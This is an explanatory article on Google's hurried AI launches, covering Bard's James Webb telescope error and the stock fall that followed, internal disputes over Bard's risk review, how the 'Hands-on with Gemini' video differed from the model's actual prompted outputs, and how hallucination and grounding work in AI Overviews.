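# Google's rushed AI launches: Bard's errors, the Gemini video and the sources behind AI Overviews

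## What did Google launch, and why was it in a hurry?

Google runs the world's most popular search engine and earns most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results. In 2023 it began adding products that use generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. It announced Bard, a chatbot, in February 2023 and renamed it Gemini a year later, after the models that by then powered it. In May 2024 it released AI Overviews, generated summaries with links that Google Search shows above its ordinary results for some queries. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a separate tab in Search that answers most queries with generated text and takes follow-up questions.

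Critics of these launches made two complaints. The first was that the products gave wrong answers, which can be checked against the facts. Bard made a factual error in Google's own publicity, and AI Overviews told people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. The second was that Google's presentations overstated what a product could do, as critics said of the "Hands-on with Gemini" video of December 2023. Checking this complaint means comparing the presentation with what the model did when Google made the recording, because a presentation can mislead even if the model's answers are accurate.

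### LaMDA, the chatbot Google kept back

Google had a capable chatbot well before Bard. In 2021 it announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a large language model for open-ended conversation. O'Brien (2023) recalled in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Google's announcement advertised the model's versatility but also warned that it could imitate and amplify misleading or hateful material. Outsiders saw little of LaMDA, though Google invited a few writers, including the novelist Robin Sloan, to try a writing assistant derived from it. Some liked the assistant as a faster kind of search engine, but it wrote dull sentences full of clichés, and Sloan found it of little use.

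In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, defended the company's restraint, telling the Associated Press that it did not want people to be able to mass-produce text and images without controls, "not at this stage". Four weeks later OpenAI, a San Francisco startup, released ChatGPT free of charge. CNBC reported that Google's staff then asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that wrong information carried far more "reputational risk" for Google, so it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Google was particularly worried that the system would give answers that sounded legitimate but were badly wrong.

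Outside observers also saw a commercial reason for caution. Google's income depends on people clicking advertisements, and a searcher who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on anything. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz of *The New York Times* that this was a "business model issue". He was by then running a startup with similar technology, so he had an interest in the argument, but the effect he described is simple enough to check against Google's later accounts.

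### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people tried it within weeks. This threatened Google because some of them might start asking ChatGPT their questions instead of using a search engine. Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, added to the threat by investing a further $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 and building OpenAI's technology into its own products.

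Google's leadership declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* in December 2022. Citing a leaked memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had held a series of meetings on AI strategy and "upended" the work of numerous groups so that they could respond to ChatGPT. One executive told the newspaper that the response was make or break for Google, a remark repeated in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). The many other articles about the code red from that month, such as SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), mostly retell this story without independent confirmation. A separate leak points the same way. In late January CNBC reported on an internal memo that asked one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a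 response to ChatGPT".

Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT did not endanger Google's hold on search because its answers were too inaccurate and out of date and its queries were too expensive to run. He also thought wrong answers would be especially harmful to a search engine, which was close to Dean's argument for waiting.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out and about three months after Ghahramani's interview. Bard ran on LaMDA, the model Google had been holding back. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) tied the announcement directly to the code red. Google kept some of its earlier caution by giving Bard to "trusted testers" first and promising a public release "in the coming weeks".

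| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the US and UK, with a waiting list |
| 6 December 2023 | Google introduces the Gemini models and publishes the "Hands-on with Gemini" video |
| 22 February 2024 | Google pauses Gemini's generation of images of people after historically inaccurate results |
| 14 May 2024 | Google releases AI Overviews to users in the US |
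| 2025 | Google tests AI Mode from March, opens it to all US users in May and expands it globally in October |
| 12 November 2026 | Google makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode |

### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

LaMDA, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT all write text in the same basic way. The software cuts the text so far, including the user's question, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates and with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. In symbols, the model gives a text of n tokens the probability

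P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over a huge number of web pages and books, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In a later stage, people or other programs score whole answers to steer the model towards helpful replies. The network picks up many facts along the way, because "Paris" very often follows "the capital of France is". But the first stage rewards likely continuations, and these can easily be false when the training text contains little about a subject.

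Suppose someone asks when a minor poet was born, and the training text mentions her twice. The model has ample evidence that the answer should be "She was born in" followed by a year, but almost none about which year. The probability is spread over dozens of plausible years, and the program picks one. The sentence reads the same whether or not the year is right. Every later token also depends on that year, so the model may go on to give the poet's age at her first book, calculated to fit the invented birth year.

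This is usually called hallucination, which means that a language model fluently produces a false statement without support in its data or sources. False statements can read as well as true ones because the model learns grammar and tone from every page of its training text, but a particular fact from only a few. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" more often, but the basic process of generating text has no step that checks whether a sentence is true.

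### What grounding changes

Google's main remedy in Search is grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from documents retrieved for the question. Google describes its version in the guide *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). AI Mode splits a question into several related searches and runs them at the same time, over the web and Google's own data, such as the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things. A custom version of Gemini then writes an answer from the results, and the page links to supporting sites. AI Overviews also use Google's ordinary ranking systems to find pages that support the summary.

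Grounding works because it changes the text that the model continues. If a retrieved page gives a poet's year of birth, the correct digits are in that text and become by far the most likely next tokens. On this basis, Google wrote that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the ways that other language-model products might.

Other errors remain, and the guide acknowledges several of them. If the retrieved page is wrong, a model that copies it accurately will repeat the mistake. This risk is greatest in a data void, a query for which the web has little or no reliable material, so jokes or spam fill the gap. The glue and rocks answers both came from real pages that were never meant as advice. The model may also misread an accurate page or miss its context. The wording of a question can affect the answer too. Google's example is that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an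 iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses. The model can also still hallucinate. Google said that AI Mode may "in rare cases" confidently present inaccurate information, but it didn't give a figure for how often this happens.

Whether an answer is true is therefore a separate question from whether the pages it links to support it. An answer is ungrounded if those pages do not fully support it, even if it is true. The poet's birthday might be correct although none of the linked pages mentions it, so the reader cannot check it. It might also be false but match a linked page word for word.

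Google tries to limit the damage at two other points. The first is when its system decides whether to show an AI Overview for a query. Google says it shows them only where it has high confidence in the quality of the response, and that it has restricted them on data voids. The second is in training, where Google rewards AI Mode's model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. The guide is Google's own account, and it includes no measurements of how well either safeguard works.

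### How many people now see the answers

In May 2025, Google said AI Overviews had more than 1.5 billion users. A year later, Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026*, his speech at Google's annual developer conference, that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. The AI Overviews figure reflects reach more than demand, because Google places them above the results whether or not anyone has asked for one. At that scale, even a very low error rate affects many people. If each of 2.5 billion users saw one AI Overview a month and one in a thousand was wrong, 2.5 million people would get a wrong answer every month.

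In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together in one search experience. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that by October Pichai was describing a merger of both with traditional Search.

Google has changed the models several times since LaMDA. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default in AI Mode for all users since 12 November 2026, and Google also uses it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Sood (2026) wrote in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* that the upgrade covers every language AI Mode supports and lets Search gather information from a wider range of websites. Paying subscribers have been able to use the newer Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode since early December (Schwartz, 2026,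 *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*).

Awadallah's prediction about advertising has so far come true only in a mild form. Pichai said in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years, and he credited the AI features. Revenue from search and related advertising still rose 12 percent year on year in the third quarter, to about $63.3 billion, down from 17 percent growth in the second. Growth slowed for the second quarter in a row, and one reason given was that AI Mode brings in less money (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*).

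## What did Bard get wrong, and who decided to release it?

Google advertised Bard by having an imaginary parent ask what to tell a nine-year-old about new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA launched in December 2021. *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), the blog post that introduced Bard on 6 February 2023, gave this as its first example of what the chatbot was for. A short animation in the post showed Bard's answer, and Google put the animation on Twitter as an advertisement.

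Bard answered with three bullet points. Two of them, about galaxies nicknamed "green peas" and galaxies 13 billion years old, were right, according to Howell (2023) in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*. The third wrongly credited the telescope with taking "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

Astronomers had in fact taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system in 2004, 17 years before the James Webb Space Telescope's launch. They used the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile. The planet, 2M1207b, is about 230 light-years away and orbits a brown dwarf, an object larger than a planet but too small to shine like a star. Astronomers confirmed in 2005 that 2M1207b was a planet, according to NASA records cited in *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023).

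Grant Tremblay, an astrophysicist at the Harvard & Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, pointed out the mistake on Twitter on 7 February. Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* includes his message, which named the 2004 paper that reported the real first image. Bruce Macintosh, an astronomer at the University of California, added that he had imaged an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system) 14 years before the Webb telescope's launch. The Shortcut's *Google's new Bard AI fluffs its first demo with factual blunder* quotes Tremblay's remark that ordinary Google Search answered the same question correctly. Reuters brought the error to a wide audience on 8 February, shortly before Google held a launch event in Paris. Some early articles said the mistake happened at the event, which Hu (2023) later corrected in *The highlights and lowlights from the Google AI event*.

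Bard's publicity may have contained a second mistake. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) checked Google's demonstrations against other sources. In one demonstration, Bard explained when certain constellations are visible, and its dates for Orion conflicted with those on several websites. Google's top search result gave January to March as the best time, and Wikipedia gave January to April. Bard also did not mention that the dates depend on the viewer's hemisphere. This case is weaker than the telescope error, because the reference sources disagree slightly and "most visible" has no exact definition.

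### Where the false claim may have come from

Google did not explain how the telescope error arose when reporters asked about it. A likely origin is a blog post of 1 September 2022, in which NASA (2022) announced that the Webb telescope had photographed an exoplanet called HIP 65426 b. The post opens by saying that "For the first time", astronomers had used the Webb telescope to take a direct picture of an exoplanet. NASA meant that this was a first for Webb, but the sentence can be misread as saying that no telescope had done it before, which is the claim in Bard's answer to the nine-year-old.

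The rest of the post rules out the loose reading. NASA's writer noted that the Hubble Space Telescope had already captured exoplanets from space, and that astronomers had discovered and photographed HIP 65426 b in 2017 with the Very Large Telescope. People can misread the same wording. Payload, a space industry newsletter, also blamed the phrasing for Bard's error, but its writer then claimed that nobody had imaged HIP 65426 b before the Webb telescope did.

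The connection to NASA's post is an inference, though the dates support part of it. LaMDA dated from 2021, and the telescope became fully operational only in July 2022, so Bard's information about its discoveries must have come from newer text. Google may have added that text in later training, or Bard may have retrieved it when answering the question. Pichai wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web", which suggests retrieval. If so, the telescope answer was an early case of a model retrieving an accurate page and misstating its contents.

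In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger quote a Google spokesperson, who said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which Google was starting that week with its trusted testers. The spokesperson also promised that Bard's answers would "meet a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", repeating a sentence from Pichai's announcement two days earlier. Outside testers can help a company estimate how often a chatbot goes wrong across many questions, but Google could have caught this error with one search, because it had picked the question itself and had the answer before it published the advertisement.

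### How much of the share fall did the error cause?

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell as much as 9 percent during trading on 8 February, and Coulter and Bensinger put the loss in market value at $100 billion. The shares closed down 7.7 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023), though Quartz and others gave 9 percent as the closing figure. Investors bore the loss, not Google itself, although many headlines said that the error had cost Google $100 billion. Several other events in the same three days may also have affected the share price.

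| Date | Events | Alphabet shares | Nasdaq index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Microsoft presents its new Bing; Tremblay points out Bard's error on Twitter | Up more than 4% | Up 1.9% |
| 8 February | Reuters reports the error; Google holds its Paris event | Down 7.7% | Down 1.7% |
| 9 February | Selling continues | Down as much as 5.1% during trading | |

Part of Wednesday's fall came from the wider market. *US STOCKS-Wall St ends lower after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink* (Valetkevitch, 2023) reported that American shares declined that day after officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, spoke of further interest rate rises. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Alphabet's leaves about 6 percentage points, worth nearly $80 billion. This rough adjustment probably subtracts slightly too much, because Alphabet was the biggest drag on the index.

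Alphabet had risen sharply the day before. AFP's *Tech announcements, muted Fed commentary boost US stocks* (2023) attributed Tuesday's gains in both Microsoft and Alphabet to their AI announcements. Alphabet shares fell at most 4 percent between Monday's close and Wednesday's close, while the Nasdaq was almost unchanged. So about half of the $100 billion loss in market value reversed the previous day's gain.

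Tuesday's rise also counts against the idea that Microsoft's event alone frightened Alphabet's investors. The event may have raised expectations for Google's reply in Paris, which disappointed people. Google's presenters did not say how or when Bard would be added to the main search engine, whereas Microsoft had already released a version of Bing with ChatGPT functions to the public. VentureBeat noted that a phone seemed to go missing during one demonstration and that the live broadcast ended abruptly. Cecily Mauran, a Mashable reporter who attended, wrote that the Bard part felt like "a last-minute addition", according to Quartz.

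Reuters found the error just before the Paris event began, so daily share prices cannot separate the effects of the two. Tremblay's tweet had made the mistake public on Tuesday, while the shares were rising, but few investors would have seen a tweet by an astronomer, so the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the error. The shares kept falling on Thursday, when the error was well known, and the two-day loss reached about $170 billion. This suggests that investors were reacting to more than one wrong sentence.

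Most analysts thought the advertisement mattered because of what it suggested about Google's position. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argued that a mistake by Bard was "not a problem in itself", since ChatGPT made them too. It said investors wondered how Google could defend its search business if it could not produce a convincing advertisement. *Alphabet Falls Most in 3 Months on Chatbot Accuracy Concerns* (Treacy, 2023) excerpts a Bloomberg article in which Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, similarly said that ChatGPT and the new Bing had created a narrative that Google's business model was under threat. For comparison, Alphabet's shares had dropped only 2.8 percent on the day after its earnings fell short of estimates.

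The error probably set off some of the selling, because Reuters' report gave investors a vivid reason to doubt Google on a day when they were already watching it closely. An estimate of "about 6 points, or $80 billion" is best read as an upper limit for the combined effect of the error and the Paris event. However, King Lip, chief strategist at a wealth management firm that owned shares in both companies, told Reuters that concerns about Alphabet might be overblown because Bing was still far behind Google in search.

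### The push to release Bard

John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told a conference on 13 February that the company had hesitated to announce a rival to ChatGPT because of mistakes like the telescope answer. He said nobody wanted to release a system that gave wrong or toxic answers, according to Fortune (2023), which cited CNBC. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

By then Google had been working towards a deadline for months. *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (Dave and Pardes, 2025) reported that in December 2022 Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. That put the deadline between 11 March and 10 April, and Bard opened on 21 March. The target explains why the release came so soon after the embarrassment in February, but it does not show that the date was fixed whatever the tests found.

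The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, published in April 2023, reported that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the company's Advanced Technology Review Council after ChatGPT's release. The research and safety executives on the council checked products for risks. Walker told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to speed up AI projects. Some answered that they would maintain safety standards.

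Much of this account comes from Jen Gennai, who attended the meeting. She directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, which was responsible for upholding the company's published AI principles. In a recording that the newspaper reviewed, she told her staff that Walker's message had been "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." This is second-hand evidence of what Walker said, though the recording is strong evidence that Gennai described it this way.

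Google had been stricter in 2020, when it announced a chatbot called Meena but decided it was too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. Gennai's group had already listed several dangers of chatbots, including false information, harm to users who became emotionally attached to them, and mass harassment online. These dangers remained after ChatGPT's success, but Google now stood to lose more business by waiting.

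### What readiness scores measured

In December 2022 Gennai called a meeting of her group and suggested that faster releases might require some compromises. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that Google scored each product in several categories to measure whether it was ready for the public. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent in some categories, such as child safety, but Google might not have time to wait for perfection in others. Gennai said that on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias in its products, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", which could be enough for a launch.

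Gennai's figure was for bias, not factual accuracy. Bloomberg did not report a threshold for factual errors or any of Bard's scores, and it did not explain what the percentages measured. A score of 85 percent could mean that 15 percent of test answers were biased, or that the team had completed 85 percent of a list of checks. The remark does show that Gennai, who headed the review group, was prepared to accept lower scores in exchange for speed, at least on bias. Bloomberg quoted her directly but did not say whether the quote came from a recording or from someone in the room.

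Some unnamed employees believed that Google's leaders were also trying to lower the public's expectations by calling new products "experiments". Google's use of that label is a matter of record.

### What employees found when they tried Bard

Shortly before the public release, Google asked its employees to test Bard. One concluded that it was "a pathological liar", according to screenshots of an internal discussion that Bloomberg saw. Another called it "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said it gave answers about scuba diving "which would likely result in serious injury or death".

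The advice described in these comments is more serious than the telescope error because a person who followed it could die. Very few people will consult a chatbot while landing a plane, but a beginner planning a dive might well. Bloomberg did not publish the questions or the answers, so outside experts could not judge how dangerous the advice was. Google's own staff did report dangerous answers before the release, but Bloomberg did not say how many answers they had tried in all, so the rate of dangerous answers is unknown.

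In February, an employee had already written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted themselves or were badly wrong on simple factual questions.

Bloomberg did not say how many of the 7,000 people who viewed the note agreed with it. They were also a small part of the company. Michigan Public's *Google shares drop $100 billion* reports that Alphabet had just cut 12,000 jobs, or about 6 percent of its workforce, which implies that roughly 188,000 people remained and that fewer than 4 percent of them saw the note. But with thousands of readers, the note was hardly a private complaint, and the people running Bard would have had difficulty missing it.

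Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Bard, faced some of the criticism in person at a company-wide meeting on 2 March. CNBC obtained audio of the meeting, and *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) recounts the exchanges. One employee called the first demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. Krawczyk replied that "Bard has not launched" and that Google had told the world it was still testing. His reply was true that day, but it did not explain the advertisement, and Google released Bard to the public 19 days later.

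Another employee asked why search should be the first big use for language models, which are good at writing human-sounding text but bad at keeping to the facts. Krawczyk answered that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, though he admitted Google could not stop people from using it like a search engine. Google's own advertisement had encouraged that use by showing a parent asking Bard for facts. When a third employee called the launch a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Pichai rejected the premise and said Google had worked on AI for a long time.

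### The risk evaluation

In March two reviewers from Gennai's group assessed Bard's risks. The New York Times and Bloomberg both reported what happened to the evaluation and included replies from Gennai.

| | The New York Times | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' view | Bard was not ready despite its safeguards, and Google should block the release | Bard was not ready because it could cause harm |
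| Gennai's action | She removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | She overruled the evaluation |
| Who described it | Two people familiar with the process | People familiar with the matter |
| Gennai's reply | Reviewers had no say in whether an experiment should proceed; she corrected wrong assumptions and added risks | The decision was not hers alone; she added risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders |

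Both articles report that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready and that Gennai did not let their judgement stand. The New York Times made the more specific accusation, saying which parts of the document she had changed. Neither newspaper published the evaluation. Their unnamed sources may also overlap, so the second article adds less confirmation than it would if the sources were known to be different.

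Gennai confirmed that she had edited the reviewers' assessment, and she did not deny to The New York Times that she had taken out the recommendation. She defended removing it by saying that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers' job did not include saying whether to proceed. Whether her edits made Bard look safer is still disputed. The two sources said that she had played down the severity of the risks, while she said that she had "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". Both statements could be true, since an editor can add risks to a list while describing each one more mildly.

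In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. The group "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. If her account is right, "overruled" oversimplifies her role, because people above her made the final choice. She did not name them, and no other account does.

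More importantly, the published accounts do not show whether these leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to block Bard. If they did, they accepted a risk that their own specialists had described to them. If Gennai had already removed the recommendation, they might have approved the launch without knowing that anyone had advised against it. That would be a worse failure of the review process, because a launch review is of little use if its conclusion does not reach the people who decide.

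The reviewers were in a weak position. Two employees told Bloomberg that outside Google's cloud business, ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Gennai's group had to review research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children, but other projects did not need a review. Current and former workers also said that Google had told the staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

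Some Google employees disagreed with the critics and told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Like most of the critics, they were anonymous, and Bloomberg reported no test results to support their comparison. Others believed that new technology should reach the public early so that feedback could improve it. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said he saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Another former employee recalled that before the code red, Google's engineers had often struggled to get access to the company's most advanced models.

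Google told The New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Fortune (2023) reported on 21 March that people still had to join a waiting list and that Google would not say how many it planned to let in.

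## How did the Gemini video differ from what the model did?

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a family of multimodal models, which take in images, sound and video as well as text. Google put the middle of the three sizes, Gemini Pro, into Bard and held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, until the following year. It also published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". Pichai shared it on Twitter, writing that the best way to understand Gemini's "underlying amazing capabilities" was to see them in action. TechCrunch reported that the video had a million views within about a day.

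In the video, a person draws and moves objects on a table while a voice, presented as Gemini's, comments on them. The person turns a squiggle into a duck, and the voice describes the drawing as it develops. It remarks that blue is an unrealistic colour for a duck, then exclaims "What the quack!" when a blue toy duck appears. The person asks some questions aloud and at other times says nothing. Gemini seems to recognise shadow puppets, follow a paper ball hidden under moving cups and put drawings of planets in order. The replies come almost at once, so the video looks like a live conversation with a system that listens and watches continuously.

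The conversation in the video never took place. A Google spokesperson told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that the company had filmed the scenes first and then tested the model "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Deseret News (2023) quotes Olson as saying that the voice in the video was reading out prompts written by people. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* adds that Google dubbed the speech in afterwards.

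Typing the prompts instead of speaking them was probably a smaller change than using still images instead of video, since software could already turn speech into text fairly well. Still images are similar to video in one respect, because Gemini handles a video as a sequence of frames, according to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the models. But a live system has to work out which frames matter in a steady stream of mostly uninformative ones, and when to speak, whereas Google's staff made those choices for the Gemini video.

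### Rock, paper, scissors

Google published some of the real prompts on the same day as the video. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), written by a creative director at Google, presented them as a guide for developers who wanted to try similar things.

In the video, a hand changes shape several times while nobody speaks. The voice soon says, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!"

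In the post, Chen first showed the model one photograph at a time. It correctly described the open hand as a right hand with the fingers spread. It took the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door" and interpreted two extended fingers as a symbol for the number two. None of these answers mentioned a game. Chen then put all three photographs in one prompt and typed, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Gemini answered, "You're playing rock, paper, scissors."

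The hint matters because very few answers fit the word "game" and pictures of three hand positions. A person had also picked one clear image of each gesture and decided when to ask. TechCrunch's writer still found it impressive that a model could recognise the game from pictures, but called the two versions "fundamentally different interactions".

The spoken line is also longer than the answer in the post, so it cannot be just a shortened version of that answer. It may come from another attempt, because Chen covered only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video.

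### The planets

Later in the video, the person lays out drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth and asks, "Is this the correct order?" Gemini replies, "No, the correct order is Sun, Earth, Saturn."

In Chen's post, the typed question "Is this the right order?" was followed by the instruction "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Gemini's answer began with the sentence viewers heard, then explained that the Sun is closest to the centre of the solar system, followed by Earth and then Saturn. Google cut the explanation, which fits its statement that it had shortened the outputs. It also cut the instruction, although Google had said nothing about shortening prompts.

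TechCrunch wondered whether Gemini had got the question wrong without this help. The post doesn't make that clear, but the short question is ambiguous. If the drawings lay in the order TechCrunch lists them (Sun, Saturn, Earth), they were already correctly ordered by size, from largest to smallest. The typed instruction specified the order the person had in mind, which Gemini seems to work out by itself in the video.

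Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later posted a different prompt for this scene. It did not mention distance from the Sun, according to TechCrunch, but told Gemini that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects in the picture. Gemini could therefore answer without the original clue, though Google gave it more guidance than viewers heard.

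### Cups and a guessing game

The cup trick needed the most preparation. Chen numbered the three positions and described the ball's location as "empty, empty, ball". Chen then gave the model two worked examples, each with images of a swap, a line naming the two cups that had moved and a line giving the ball's new position. For a third swap, Gemini filled in both lines correctly. The video showed only a success, but Chen wrote that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors.

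This format made the task much easier than following the ball as three similar cups moved continuously. The model only had to recognise which cups were changing places in a few selected images and then update a short list.

Google's staff supplied ideas as well as instructions. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) includes creating games among the abilities the video demonstrated. But in Chen's post, a person thought of a geography game in which players point at a map, wrote the rules and gave an example round about Greenland. Gemini contributed a new clue, about a country with kangaroos and koalas, and judged whether the person had pointed at Australia.

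### What Google disclosed

Google published information about the editing in three places. The table is based on Mon's description of the video and its YouTube page, and on Chen's post.

| Place | What Google disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Caption at the start of the video | "Sequences shortened throughout" | The typed prompts and still images |
| YouTube description, below the "more" button | It had reduced latency (the delay before a reply) and shortened Gemini's outputs | The length of the real delay, the typed prompts, the still images and the hints |
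| Chen's post, linked from the description | Many of the real prompts, images and answers | The duck scene, response times, failure rates and which size of Gemini it used |

A viewer who read only the caption would think that Google had trimmed a live recording. The description gives the same impression, because it says the delay was reduced, which suggests a live exchange. Only the post explained how people had communicated with the model, and viewers had to expand the description and follow a link to find it. Pichai's tweet included the video but none of these explanations.

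The missing duck scene matters because it opens the video and looks the most spontaneous. TechCrunch's writer began to doubt that it had happened in any form. The omission leaves outsiders unable to check the answers, but it is not evidence that Google invented them, since Chen never promised a full list.

### "The video is completely real"

Sissie Hsiao, the vice president whom Google had given 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, defended the video at a conference on 11 December. In *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, Robison (2023) quoted her as saying, "The video is completely real. All the prompts and the model responses are real." She added that Google had shortened parts and had disclosed this in the video.

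Her claim about the responses is plausible, and TechCrunch accepted that Gemini seemed to have generated them. Her claim about the prompts is harder to reconcile with the planet scene, where the spoken question lacks the instruction in Chen's post. The claim could still be true if Google also ran the shorter prompt, but Google has not published such a run.

Even if all the answers were real, the video could mislead people about how the system produced them. Google's evidence shows the model answering "You're playing rock, paper, scissors" when given three chosen photographs and a hint. In the video, it appears to give that answer after watching a silent hand, which would also require it to pick out the relevant moments, realise that they formed a game and decide to speak without being asked. The video misleads about speed too, because a one-second delay and a thirty-second delay would look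 the same after editing, and Google never gave the original response times.

Vinyals defended the video differently, writing that it illustrated what user experiences "built with Gemini could look like" and "We made it to inspire developers." This describes a concept video, which companies often make for products that do not exist yet. But Google had titled the video "Hands-on" and introduced it as a selection of "our favorite interactions", both of which suggest that the interactions had already happened. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* compared it to a cinematic game trailer. TechCrunch argued that nobody would have minded if an opening line had called it a stylised version of the researchers' tests.

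Hsiao defended the video as a record of what Gemini did, and Vinyals defended it as a picture of what Gemini might do. Google also told TechCrunch that it had been "upfront and transparent" about the edits, and a spokesperson asked the site to remove the word "faked" from its headline. "Faked" is a fair description of the live conversation but too strong for the answers, which were probably genuine.

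### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's self-regulation system, examined the video during routine monitoring. It asked whether Google had accurately shown how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts, and how quickly. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) announced on 12 September 2024, nine months after the launch, that Google had unlisted the video voluntarily.

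Google agreed to unlist the video, which would keep it out of search results, and not to post it on other channels. People could still watch it alongside Chen's post. The division closed the case without reviewing the claims on their merits, so it never ruled on whether the video was deceptive. For compliance purposes, it would still treat the claims as though it had recommended that Google stop making them. Google said it was "pleased to accept" this resolution.

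Mon, a lawyer who writes about advertising, reported that the division was not concerned that people would be misled if they saw the video and the post together. That supports the view that the main fault was separating the video from the post. The remedy came too late for the original audience, most of whom had presumably watched the video in its first days. Mon advised other companies to disclose any important edits clearly and to be careful with edits that exaggerate performance.

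### The 90 percent score

At the launch, Google also announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0 percent on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and biology. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, called Gemini the first AI model "to outperform human experts" on the test, according to Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck*. The benchmark's creators put human experts at 89.8 percent, 0.2 points below Gemini Ultra's score.

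On its Gemini web page, Google compared this score with 86.4 percent for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, although the two models had been tested differently. OpenAI had used "5-shot" prompting, in which the model sees five example questions with their answers before answering a new one. Google had used a more elaborate method, which it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

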